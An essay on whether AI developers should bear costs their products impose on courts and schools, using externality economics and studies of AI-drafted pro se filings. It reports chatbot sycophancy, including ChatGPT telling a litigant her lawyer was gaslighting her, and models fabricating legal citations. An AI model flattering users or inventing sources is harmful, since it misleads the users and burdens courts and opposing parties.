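# Should AI Developers Pay for the Costs Their Products Impose on Courts, Schools and Verification?

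## Costs that fall on others, and the ways to charge for them

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, has made such material cheap to produce. But people still have to read, judge and check it, and many of them work for courts, schools, scientific journals and software projects. An institutional cost is the extra time and money that such an organisation spends because of AI products it did not choose to use. Some lawyers and economists think AI companies should bear these costs, through a tax, a lawsuit or some other charge. Their arguments draw on an older literature about factory smoke, straying cattle and noisy neighbours.

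A Florida case shows these costs on a small scale. A disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction, who was representing himself, had sent a trial court more than 70 documents since April 2025, many of them allegedly AI-generated. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, reported that an appeal court had ordered the clerk to reject any further documents from him unless a lawyer in good standing had signed them. Until then, the court had to take in each document and decide what to do about it. The drafts probably cost him almost nothing, and the chatbot company kept any subscription fee while the public paid for the clerk's work.

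Much of this cost never appears in a budget. Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, wrote in October 2026 that "judges are a limited human resource", in a case where a man representing himself had relied on AI for his submissions. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) also quoted Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, who pointed out that the province already had too few judges to hear each day's applications. When a judge spends an hour on an irrelevant submission, somebody else waits an hour longer. According to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, complaints to British councils and other public bodies have also grown in number and length, and the staff who answer them have no extra money.

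### A tax equal to the damage

Economists call such a cost an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone who was not party to it and is not included in the price. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count the work of verifying and correcting AI output among the externalities of AI, because the content is cheap to make and the checking falls to users, platforms and public institutions. The relevant figure for setting a charge is the marginal external cost, which is the cost to others of one more unit of the activity and can differ a lot from the average. One more filing in a quiet court takes a little of a clerk's time, but in a crowded court it delays everybody behind it.

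The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax could correct a market that ignores such costs. An invented example shows how. Suppose that competing companies sell AI-drafted court filings at $20 each, which is also what a filing costs them to produce. The keenest buyer would pay $100, and willingness to pay falls by $1 with every further thousand filings. With Q for the number of filings in thousands, people buy until

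100 − Q = 20, so Q = 80.

Now let each filing also take up $30 of court time. The 80,000th filing is worth $20 to its buyer and uses up $50 of resources, of which $20 is the company's and $30 the court's. Filings are worth what they cost only up to the point where

100 − Q = 20 + 30, so Q = 50.

A tax of $30 per filing raises the price to $50, and buyers then choose to buy only 50,000. The 30,000 filings no longer made were worth an average of $35 each to their buyers but cost society $50 each, so society gains $15 on each, or $450,000 a year. A per-unit tax equal to the marginal external cost is called a Pigouvian tax. Economists say it makes buyers and sellers internalise the cost, meaning that they pay it and so take it into account in their decisions.

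Even with the tax, courts in the example still handle 50,000 AI-drafted filings, at a cost of $1.5 million. The tax raises that amount, but the money goes to the treasury, and courts receive it only if the law requires that. A flat $30 per filing also encourages companies to sell fewer filings, but not to produce ones that take less of a court's time.

Somebody also has to find out that the figure is $30, and with AI even the number of units is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how Stanford researchers ran an AI detector (software that estimates from a text alone whether AI produced it) on complaints filed in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. The detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

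### Who bears a tax in the end

In the example the law could send the tax bill to the companies, and the buyers would still pay all of it, since the price goes from $20 to $50. The question of who bears a charge after prices and wages have adjusted is the question of its incidence. In a competitive market, and for a fairly small tax, the answer depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, E<sub>S</sub>, is the percentage by which sellers raise output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, E<sub>D</sub>, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases, written here as a positive number. Then

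buyers' share of the tax = E<sub>S</sub> / (E<sub>S</sub> + E<sub>D</sub>).

If E<sub>S</sub> is 2 and E<sub>D</sub> is 0.5, buyers bear 2 / 2.5, or 80%, of the tax. They pay $24 of a $30 tax through higher prices, and sellers lose the other $6. If the two elasticities are swapped, buyers bear 20%. The side that responds more to a change in price bears less of the tax. In the filings example, the companies could supply any quantity at $20, so their elasticity is infinite and buyers bear 100%.

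Pass-through is the share of a charge that reaches buyers as higher prices. For AI, it probably varies by customer. A person who can switch to a free model has elastic demand and will escape most of the charge. A small company that has built its product around one developer's model can't switch so easily. Faivre and Cen worry that the burden could fall on small firms and poorer users, but they point out that pass-through is often how a corrective tax works, because a higher price reduces the harmful use.

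The formula assumes competition, and without it the tax may be a mistake. If a single company sold all the filings in the example, it would maximise its profit by charging $60 and selling 40,000, which is already fewer than the best number of 50,000. The $30 tax would raise its price by only half that amount, to $75, but would cut its sales to 25,000, even further from the best number. A handful of companies develop the leading AI models, so the tax could have this effect, though those companies also compete hard on price.

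### Coase's reply

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) attacked the approach of Pigou's followers, who asked how to restrain the party that does the harm. Coase argued that harm is reciprocal. Protecting the neighbours from a factory's smoke harms the factory and its customers, so we should ask which harm is worse. Likewise, keeping AI-drafted filings out of court harms the people who would have filed them.

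Coase went on to argue that the parties can often settle the matter themselves, and that the law's choice of whom to blame then makes no difference to what gets produced. His example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. A herd of two steers destroys three tons of crop a year and a herd of three destroys six, and a ton sells for $1. The third steer therefore does $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, adding that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to leave the steer out, and the rancher who keeps it gives up the $3. Either way he adds the steer only when it earns him more than $3 on top of its other costs. Liability changes who is richer and leaves the size of the herd alone. (Even that last part needs a qualification. What people will pay for silence or clean air depends on how rich they are, so a rule that makes one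 side richer can shift the bargain somewhat.)

All this holds only if bargaining costs nothing, and Coase said it costs a good deal. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He thought government regulation was most likely to improve on the market where many people are involved, as with smoke.

Courts and schools face every one of these obstacles with AI. To bargain, a court would have to know which company's model had produced a filing, and detectors cannot reliably show whether any model was used. There are thousands of courts and many more schools, each with a small stake and none with a budget for negotiations. If one school district paid a developer to make its chatbot refuse to write homework essays, every other district would benefit for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. It would also be very odd for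 a court to sell a company the right to send it bad arguments. Courts are in a worse position than schools because they cannot refuse what people send. Judges have an obligation to receive long submissions and consider how to deal with them, the law professor Amy Salyzyn told Mach.

So the bargain won't happen, and the law's starting point decides who pays. At present that is mostly the institution.

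Coase's objection to taxes still applies, however. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, and a $100 tax induces the owner to install a filter that costs $90 a year to run. If the residents could have avoided the damage for $40, by moving or taking precautions, the tax wastes $50. Coase's remedy, if one insisted on taxes, was to tax the residents too, for the costs their presence imposes on the factory. A school that bills AI developers for the trouble their products cause, but keeps setting the same take-home essay, is in the residents' position.

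### Who can avoid the cost most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, turned this into a test for lawmakers. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, would put the costs of accidents or pollution on the party that can avoid them most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the costs should go to the party that can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act. Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*, describe Calabresi's early work as trying to give both the people who cause accidents and their victims a reason to behave sensibly, not to prevent every accident.

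At least four parties could be the cheapest avoider of a cost that AI imposes: the developer that trains the model, the deployer that builds a product on it, the user of that product, and the institution that receives the result. Which one it is depends on the cost.

When a model makes up court cases and cites them as real, a lawyer can look up each case in minutes, but a litigant without a lawyer may not know where to look. The deployer of a legal drafting product can have software check every citation against a database before the user sees the draft. The developer can train its model to invent less, which helps every deployer at once, but it doesn't know which of the model's texts will end up before a judge. Checking would be most expensive for the court, since a clerk would have to check the citations in every filing, including those from people who didn't use AI. The deployer therefore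 seems able to prevent the problem at the lowest cost. Often the deployer is also the developer, because many people draft their filings with a general chatbot.

Griffin complained of submissions so long and wordy that nobody could follow them. A court can impose a page limit at almost no cost, while a developer would have to guess which texts are too long, and for whom. The court is therefore the cheapest avoider of this cost, at least until the limit starts to shut out people with genuine but complicated claims.

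When the answer is unclear, Calabresi and Melamed's fallback favours charging the developer. A developer has an account or a contract with most of its deployers and users, and it can change prices, terms and the model's behaviour for all of them in a day. Courts and schools have no contract with the developer or the deployer. But a higher price falls on careful and careless users alike, and a developer that releases its model for anyone to download has no contract with the people who run it.

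### The arguments for and against charging developers

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues on the TeachPrivacy blog that AI developers should be charged for the costs they impose on others. He says AI already works like a tax on society because AI companies leave others to pay for much of what their products cost. His list covers electricity and water, personal data, copyrighted work, displaced workers, deepfakes and other direct harm to people, and the labour of cleaning up. That labour includes the hours schools spend on students' improper use of AI, with detection tools he calls extremely unreliable, and the work of journals overwhelmed by AI-generated submissions. Solove thinks AI has a lot of promise and does not want to stop it. He wants companies to internalise the costs so that the market can show which uses are worth having, which he says is currently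 hidden by investors' money and other people's unpaid labour.

The point about hidden prices is a good one, as the filings example shows. If investors covered half the production cost and a filing sold for $10, people would buy 90,000 of them, 40,000 more than the best number. But not all the costs on the list are clearly externalities. Investors bear their own losses, so those do not count. Faivre and Cen do not treat the replacement of workers as an externality in itself, though they think it may have wider effects that are. The clean-up work done by schools and journals fits the definition much better, because they were not party to the transactions that created it. However, Solove does not estimate the cost of that work, and setting a charge would require an estimate.

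Only benefits to third parties are a reason to lower the tax. What a user gains from a filing is already in the example, as the user's willingness to pay. Critics can argue that developers shouldn't pay for all the harm their products do, because they don't capture all the good. TechRadar's headline about the "free lawyer" describes a burden for British councils, but also help that the people complaining could not have afforded. That help is a gain to users, so it doesn't justify a lower tax. If an average filing also did $10 of good to strangers, say by exposing a mistake that a council had been making with everybody, the right tax would be $20 instead of $30.

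A better version of the argument is that willingness to pay understates what help is worth to a poor person with a strong claim, who may be able to pay very little for it. Calabresi and Melamed allow that a society may want everyone to have a minimum of certain goods, such as education, whatever they can pay. Anyone who counts access to a court among those goods has a reason to limit any charge that raises the price of drafting help.

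Users also bear some responsibility. The man in Florida chose to send those documents, and the court's order was directed at him, not at an AI company. A charge on developers would also affect thousands of people who use the same chatbot carefully, and it might weaken the sense that whoever signs a document is responsible for it. But users are often poor targets for penalties, because many cannot afford one and a person without legal training may be unable to tell that an argument is nonsense.

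Institutions also have a duty to adapt, as in Coase's smoke example. Some of the problems they now blame on AI began before it, such as Mok's shortage of judges, which had several causes. If developers paid the full bill for every take-home essay, a school would have less reason to find a better way to examine its students. But adapting also harms some people. Requiring a lawyer to sign every filing is reasonable for one man who has already filed 70 documents, but as a general rule it would close the courts to people who can't afford a lawyer.

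These objections support charging developers less than the full institutional cost, though none of them shows that the right charge is zero. A charge on developers is hardest to defend where the user or the institution could avoid the cost for less than the developer could.

### Four routes and three aims

Governments have four main ways to make developers pay. A tax charges a set amount per unit of something, such as revenue, electricity or tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and by which their use is billed). Extended producer responsibility, already used for packaging and old electronics, makes producers handle their products after sale or pay for the handling. Liability lets an institution sue the developer for its losses. A duty to supply tools requires developers to provide a means of recognising AI output, such as a detector or provenance marking (information,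 such as a watermark, added to the output when it is made).

The choice among these options depends partly on who has to measure the harm, and when. A legislature setting a tax must estimate the harm in advance, for all cases together. A court awarding damages assesses one case at a time, after the harm has occurred, and must also decide what the developer is liable for. Sarel, in *Restraining ChatGPT*, asks whether developers should pay for any harm their systems cause (strict liability) or only for harm caused by carelessness. Kennedy and Fisher trace a long dispute over how exact such measurements have to be. The economist Mitchell Polinsky warned that people will cause harm and pay for it too often if officials set damages too low, and too seldom if they set them too high. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell replied that it is enough to get the average right. James Krier and Stewart Schwab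 doubted that anybody could find out the average cheaply, and for AI-drafted filings their doubt seems justified for now. A duty to supply tools avoids the problem because nobody has to put a price on the harm, but it leaves institutions to do the checking at their own expense.

The right design for a charge also depends on its purpose, and Faivre and Cen distinguish three. The first is to correct behaviour. For that, the tax base should be as close to the harm as possible and something the payer can reduce, and the rate should match the marginal external cost.

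The second aim is to redistribute money from those who gain from AI to those who bear its costs. A tax on developers' profits would suit this aim better than a tax on each filing, and its rate would not have to depend on the harm. But a tax on profits mostly leaves a company's most profitable price and sales volume unchanged, so the courts would receive as many filings as before. *We Need a ChatGPT Tax to Compensate Society for AI’s Blunders* (Bloomberg Tax, July 2023), an early proposal with this second aim, called for a tax on AI because many of the writers and artists whose work had gone into the models could never be identified and paid directly.

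The third aim is to raise revenue, and Faivre and Cen are thinking mainly of funding the public bodies that are supposed to oversee AI. In the United States, fees on tobacco companies already help pay for tobacco regulation. This aim conflicts with correction, because a charge that changes behaviour leaves less to charge for. If developers found a way to keep useless filings out of the courts, a tax on those filings would raise nothing, even though it would have succeeded as a correction.

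Even a tax that raises a lot of money may do little for courts. Unless the statute earmarks the revenue, it can go to any public purpose. In the United States, most recent proposals to tax AI are federal, while court clerks' wages usually come from state or county budgets.

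## Courts: AI-drafted filings by people without lawyers

Any charge on AI developers has to start from an estimate of what their products cost other people. Courts should be the easiest place to get one, because they log every document filed, with its date, the type of case and whether the filer had a lawyer. A cheap chatbot seems most likely to change the behaviour of people who conduct a case without a lawyer, whom American lawyers call pro se litigants.

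The largest study so far, Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), examined 46 million docket entries and more than 4.5 million civil cases in the US federal courts since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. A docket is the court's running list of events in a case, such as motions, replies, orders and hearing dates.

### More people are suing on their own

For almost two decades, about 11% of cases were pro se. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, which ended that September, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before AI to 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers stayed about level, which suggests that most of the new pro se cases are additional, though some people may have dropped their lawyers while others hired one.

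The pattern of growth in pro se filings is consistent with AI being the cause. Nearly all of the growth comes from plaintiffs, while the number of pro se defendants fell slightly. Growth is strongest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is setting out the facts in the right form. In areas that need long specialist work, such as patents and securities fraud, the pro se share barely moved. The growth also happened almost everywhere at once, and in all but six states, pro se filings in 2025 exceeded the highest figure for any year before AI.

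Shah and Levy also counted the docket entries in the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, the average pro se case had 23.3 entries, up 38% from 16.9 before AI. There were also nearly 90% more pro se cases per court, so pro se docket entries per court rose 158%. That figure covers only the latest quarter available, and the average rise since late 2022 was 64%.

But docket entries are a poor measure of what filings cost courts, because an entry can be a one-line notice or a 200-page motion, and Shah and Levy have no data on hours or money. Congress fixes the number of federal judges, so extra work should cause delays, yet pro se cases take no longer to finish than they used to. Many of the new entries may be trivial, or judges and clerks may be working harder. Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, by 23%, possibly because lawyers draft with AI too. A charge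 based only on filings by people without lawyers would not cover that increase.

Shah and Levy also ran 200 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The 18% represents only 36 documents, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 13% to 24%. The sample also mixes lawyers' complaints with pro se ones, and it comes from an archive that mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute to. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, their share is higher than 18%.

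### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the pattern they found. Everyone got access to ChatGPT on the same day, so they had no group without it for comparison. They call their paper "necessarily descriptive" and say only that the numbers are hard to explain unless AI played some role.

The main rival explanation is financial hardship. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt and missed payments, and argues that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. This does not fit the federal data very well. People sued over debts are defendants, and the growth is among plaintiffs. A second large study, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, also found that the share of pro se litigants who had their filing fee waived because they couldn't afford it fell from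 42.3% to 35.9%.

The critique makes a better argument that politics contributed to the growth. In 2025 the Trump administration cut back the federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of people who can't afford to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions by October, and the Justice Department's civil rights division froze new litigation. As a result, people may have gone to court themselves, in the same areas where the growth is strongest. This could explain part of the increase of 10,000 pro se cases in fiscal year 2025, but it can't explain the earlier growth, since the annual number was already about 8,000 above its old average by September 2024.

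Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, a research body that serves those courts, asked in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*: "Is AI driving litigation that otherwise would not have come to court?" He said nobody had been able to answer it.

The evidence is even thinner for state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reported that civil filings in these courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Court researchers suspected that AI contributed but weren't sure. It seems unlikely that AI explains much of the increase, because Pangram found AI text in only 1% of federal complaints in 2023, and contract disputes include the debt cases that companies file in bulk.

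### What happens to the new cases

Shah and Levy found little sign of an increase in bad lawsuits, which might be expected if suing becomes cheaper. Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% before AI to 63% since, settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reached a gloomier result by comparing complaints with each other. He scored 12,842 complaints filed without a lawyer on three features typical of AI text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. He flagged those above a threshold. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score that high, so he subtracted their share. That left 13.9% of the complaints written freely rather than on a court's standard form.

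The flagged complaints look more professional than the others, with about 6 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4, but they did worse. Among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% against 39%). Law360 added that plaintiffs who filed them won less often, 6.4% of the time against 8.4%. That comparison counts only cases in which a court gave judgment for one side. The flagged group had just 47 of those, so the 6.4% represents three wins, and Cohen-Sasson does not treat the difference as meaningful.

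The two studies are compatible. Flagged complaints made up about 17% of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison. If 17% of cases have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by 1.3 points. Shah and Levy found a three-point rise in a figure that covers all pro se cases, so their totals could easily include a 7.5-point gap without revealing it.

How far to trust the gap itself is less clear. Flagged complaints are newer on average because the flagged share grew over time. New cases that have already finished are mostly those that ended quickly, often by dismissal, which could make the gap look larger than it is. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by giving every case the same 180 days, but Cohen-Sasson compares all finished cases and warns that many recent ones are still pending. On the other hand, his flagged group must include some complaints that people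 wrote themselves, which would make the gap look smaller.

Cohen-Sasson offers several reasons why polished complaints might fail. Federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and extra citations don't help with that. The effort of drafting used to discourage people from filing weak cases, and AI has removed most of it. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so a person with a hopeless claim may come away more confident. His data can't separate these reasons, but the difference matters for any charge on developers. A developer can't do much about how easy drafting has become, since that is what the product is for, but it could train its model to tell users frankly when a claim is too late or belongs in another court.

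### Detectors and the size of the bill

Basing a charge on AI-drafted filings requires counting them, and the Stanford paper *Detection Objection* (November 2026) shows how uncertain such a count is. Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and repeats standard phrases, so detectors have few clues to whether AI wrote it, and commercial detectors may never have been trained on it. According to Stanford HAI, this is why the results for Santa Clara County in the previous section ranged from 10% to 98%.

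To do better, the researchers needed filings they knew had been written with AI's help. They found them in a database of cases where judges had caught someone citing decisions that don't exist. They combined nearly 1,000 of these filings with a set of controls to make PhantomDocket, a benchmark (a test set with known answers) that shows how a detector scores real AI-assisted legal writing.

Their second tool, ScoreMix, estimates what share of a batch of filings looks more like the hallucinated ones than like those from before ChatGPT. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a calibration of this kind can work. Suppose a detector gives a high score to 80% of the hallucinated filings and to 5% of the old ones. If 35% of this year's complaints get a high score, and s is the share that AI helped to write, then

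0.80 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s) = 0.35, so s = 0.40.

The detector flagged 35% of filings, but the estimate is 40% after correcting for the AI text it misses and the human text it wrongly flags. The method isn't reliable for judging any single filing. It probably also misses careful users, because a thoroughly rewritten filing won't look much like a chatbot's prose. A person who didn't check the citations is likely to have left that prose as it was.

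Stanford researchers estimated that the AI-assisted share of the Santa Clara complaints they examined was more than a third in 2026, up from almost nothing in 2022. The estimate excludes debt collection cases, and San Francisco's figure was similar, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Among people without lawyers in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Among lawyers, it was about a third.

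The choice of detector setting could change a charge on AI developers almost tenfold, as an invented example shows. A county court used to receive 8,000 complaints a year and now receives 10,000. Each takes $500 of staff time, so the court spends an extra $1 million a year. The county decides to bill AI developers for part of that increase, in proportion to the share of complaints that AI drafted. On its strictest setting, the detector attributes 10% of complaints to AI, and the bill is $100,000. On its loosest setting, it attributes 98% to AI, and the bill is $980,000, although the court's costs are the same.

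Suppose we knew for certain that people used AI to draft 35% of the complaints, or 3,500. The bill would be $350,000, but it would probably still be wrong, because the share measures how many complaints were drafted with AI, not how many were filed because of it. AI caused the whole $1 million if the 2,000 extra complaints all came from people who could never have written one without it, and none of it if the extra complaints came from a recession and all 3,500 AI users would have sued anyway.

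The missing number can be written into a formula. Let A be the number of AI-drafted complaints and F the number of those that people would have filed anyway. With c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>H</sub> for the cost of handling an AI-drafted and a hand-drafted complaint,

cost caused by AI = A × c<sub>A</sub> − F × c<sub>H</sub>.

Suppose a court receives 3,500 AI-drafted complaints a year (A), and a complaint costs $500 to handle whether or not AI drafted it. AI adds $1 million to the court's annual costs if 1,500 of those complaints would have been filed anyway (F), and nothing if all 3,500 would have been. If all would have been filed anyway but the AI-drafted versions are clearer and cost only $450 each to handle, AI saves the court $175,000 a year. If they are wordier and cost $600, AI costs the court an extra $350,000. Detectors can help estimate A. To estimate F, researchers would need an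 event that gave some people access to AI and not others, and nobody has found one yet.

### Fabricated citations

When a filing cites a court decision that doesn't exist, AI is almost always the reason, and a judge can find the problem without an AI detector by looking up the decision. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the database of such cases that the Stanford researchers used. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported that he had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide as of April 2026, about 800 of them from US courts. He had recently recorded ten cases from ten different courts in one day.

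*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, many of them by lawyers, and finds that the number is growing from year to year. Many people had expected the problem to go away, either because newer models would fabricate less or because penalties would deter people.

Still, 800 known cases are very few beside the millions of civil cases filed in American courts every year. The database includes only fabrications that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about, so the true number must be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Once judges know that any citation might be invented, they also have to check the genuine ones. Slomanson (2026), in *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget*, describes how emerging rules are pressing California judges and arbitrators to verify citations more aggressively when their resources are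 already short.

Software could do some of this checking, and a company selling a legal drafting product could run it before the user sees the text, as suggested in the previous section. To test how well this works, Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 short excerpts from legal briefs and asked five AI models to find them. The best result came from GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, working as an agent that could look things up over many steps. It caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55%. Together, these figures imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It also needed about 15 steps per excerpt.

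Newer models surely do better, but Liu and colleagues noted that many court decisions are in commercial databases that charge for access, and a better model doesn't change that. A large deployer can buy a subscription, but a person drafting with a free chatbot or a volunteer building a free checking tool usually can't. So the deployer can probably still prevent fabricated citations more cheaply than anyone else, though the check costs more than a simple look-up.

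### What courts charge the users

Courts already make the person who signed an AI-drafted filing pay for its errors. The largest penalties fall on lawyers. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, OPB reported. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who had to leave a case and pay the other side's lawyers up to $10,000. Some judges are more lenient. In Los Angeles a lawyer for the insurer State Farm had to pay $999.99, one cent less than the amount that triggers a report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

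Courts seldom fine people without lawyers, and when they do, the fines are smaller. TechRound counted at least 24 such people fined over their use of AI since mid-2023, including a plaintiff in Illinois who had to pay $1,500 for complaints that cited invented cases. The federal courts alone received about 73,000 pro se cases in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. If one in ten of those litigants used AI, there was about one fine for every 300 users. If every fine were $1,500, that would average $5 per user, which is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour. Most users won't have heard of the fines, and those who can't tell a real citation from an invented one don't know they are at risk.

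The fines are also limited to false statements, and an accurate complaint can still be 300 pages long. Courts can respond to excessive volume by striking documents, dismissing the case or, as in the Florida case in the previous section, refusing further filings that no lawyer has signed. According to FindLaw, a federal court in Georgia warns pro se litigants of sanctions for filings that cause needless delay or expense. One federal judge in Ohio forbids AI altogether in his cases, but he can enforce the rule only if the user admits to using AI or the text makes it evident.

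The ordinary filing fee is $405 in federal court and about half that in a typical state court. It is the closest thing courts have to the per-filing tax in the previous section's example, and it applies whether the plaintiff, a lawyer or a chatbot wrote the complaint. The fee probably covers a small part of what a contested case costs. Legislatures deliberately keep it low because they want people to be able to sue, and courts waive it for those who can't pay.

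No developer or deployer pays any of these charges. The charges could affect them indirectly if users who feared a fine switched to a product that checks its citations, but $5 per person gives users little reason to switch.

### The people who gain

These costs have to be weighed against a very large unmet need for legal help. About three-quarters of the 15 million civil cases in American state courts each year involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer, according to *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026). In California, defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases. Most of those who don't respond lose by default, whether or not they owed the money.

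Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities that had rejected his son, alleging racial discrimination. He contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, and none would take the case. He and his son then drafted the complaints with AI, and by August 2026 they had partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits, Law360 reported. Without AI there would probably have been no lawsuit, so by the formula above AI caused the full cost of handling it, even though a judge found that part of it deserves a hearing.

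Some judges see a benefit for the courts as well. MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell was not necessarily worried by the surge. She and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even though there may be more work overall. This is plausible because judges must read pro se filings generously and look for a valid claim in them, which takes longer when the text is handwritten and muddled. But nobody has timed judges on the two kinds of filing, so this is an impression, and other judges have the opposite one. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed a pro se suit, complaining that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sort through them.

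The gains don't seem to go mainly to the poorest. Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in his data before, against 70.2% of the others, which suggests that AI does bring in newcomers. But the people who filed them were not clearly more likely to have a fee waiver. And some users end up worse off. James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer, told Law360 about an opponent who had filed five or six very long amended complaints that he believed AI had helped to write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

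### Which part of the work is a harm

If chatbots raised the share of California debt defendants who respond to the lawsuit from 9% to 30%, courts would have far more work, because a contested case takes much longer than a default judgment. Under the previous section's definition, that extra work would be an institutional cost caused by AI. Yet few people would want to use a tax to prevent it, because courts exist to hear both sides.

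The same goes for a good share of the new federal cases. A filing takes up the court's time whoever wrote it, so the externality comes from the filing, not the AI. Society already charges a fee for filing and has chosen to keep it low. A charge only on AI-drafted complaints would make filing more expensive for people who can't afford a lawyer but not for those who can, unless it also covered lawyers' AI tools.

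It's possible to get a rough idea of how much of the new work is worthwhile. Among pro se cases that end within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, in Shah and Levy's data. A plaintiff who settles has usually got something. Before AI there were about three dismissals for every settlement, and among the additional cases there are between two and three. By this measure the new cases are no worse than the old ones. They are mostly unsuccessful, as pro se cases have always been, and several hundred more people a quarter now reach a settlement. (Some defendants do settle weak claims just to be rid of them, and cheap AI drafting could make that more common.)

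Cohen-Sasson points out that people value being heard even when they lose, so a dismissed case isn't pure waste. But other people wait longer while the court deals with a hopeless claim, and the defendant has to pay a lawyer to answer it. Those legal fees fall outside the court's budget, and one insurer, Nippon Life, is suing OpenAI to recover its own.

The remaining work helps nobody, including the person who filed. It comes from invented citations, padded arguments, repeated amended versions and claims that any honest adviser would have talked the user out of. A charge on developers makes most sense for this part, since they could reduce it without keeping anyone out of court. It is smaller than the headline figures, and apart from the citations it is very hard to count. An AI detector can't identify it, because Zhong's complaint and a worthless one may carry the same traces of a chatbot.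 Counting dismissals doesn't isolate it either, since judges dismissed most cases like these before chatbots existed. Somebody would have to read a sample of the filings and judge the merit of each, which only the courts do for now.

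## Nippon Life v. OpenAI: suing the developer for the cost of a user's filings

A plaintiff in a lawsuit has to prove only what happened in its own case and what that cost, not how many filings AI has added to a whole court system. In March 2026 the American subsidiary of the Japanese insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for the cost of answering one woman's court filings. The case appears to be one of the first to accuse an AI company directly of practising law without a licence (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*).

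### A settled claim and 87 filings

The facts below come from the insurer's complaint, Nippon Life (2026), and no court has tested them yet. Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, which had a group disability policy with the insurer. She received benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow until November 2021, when the insurer decided she no longer counted as disabled. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, accepting a payment and giving up all further claims over the policy. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", which means she could not bring it again.

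A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the settlement because she thought it rested on errors and omissions. He replied that this was impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said he was. She then fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, drafted by ChatGPT, in which she alleged that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it.

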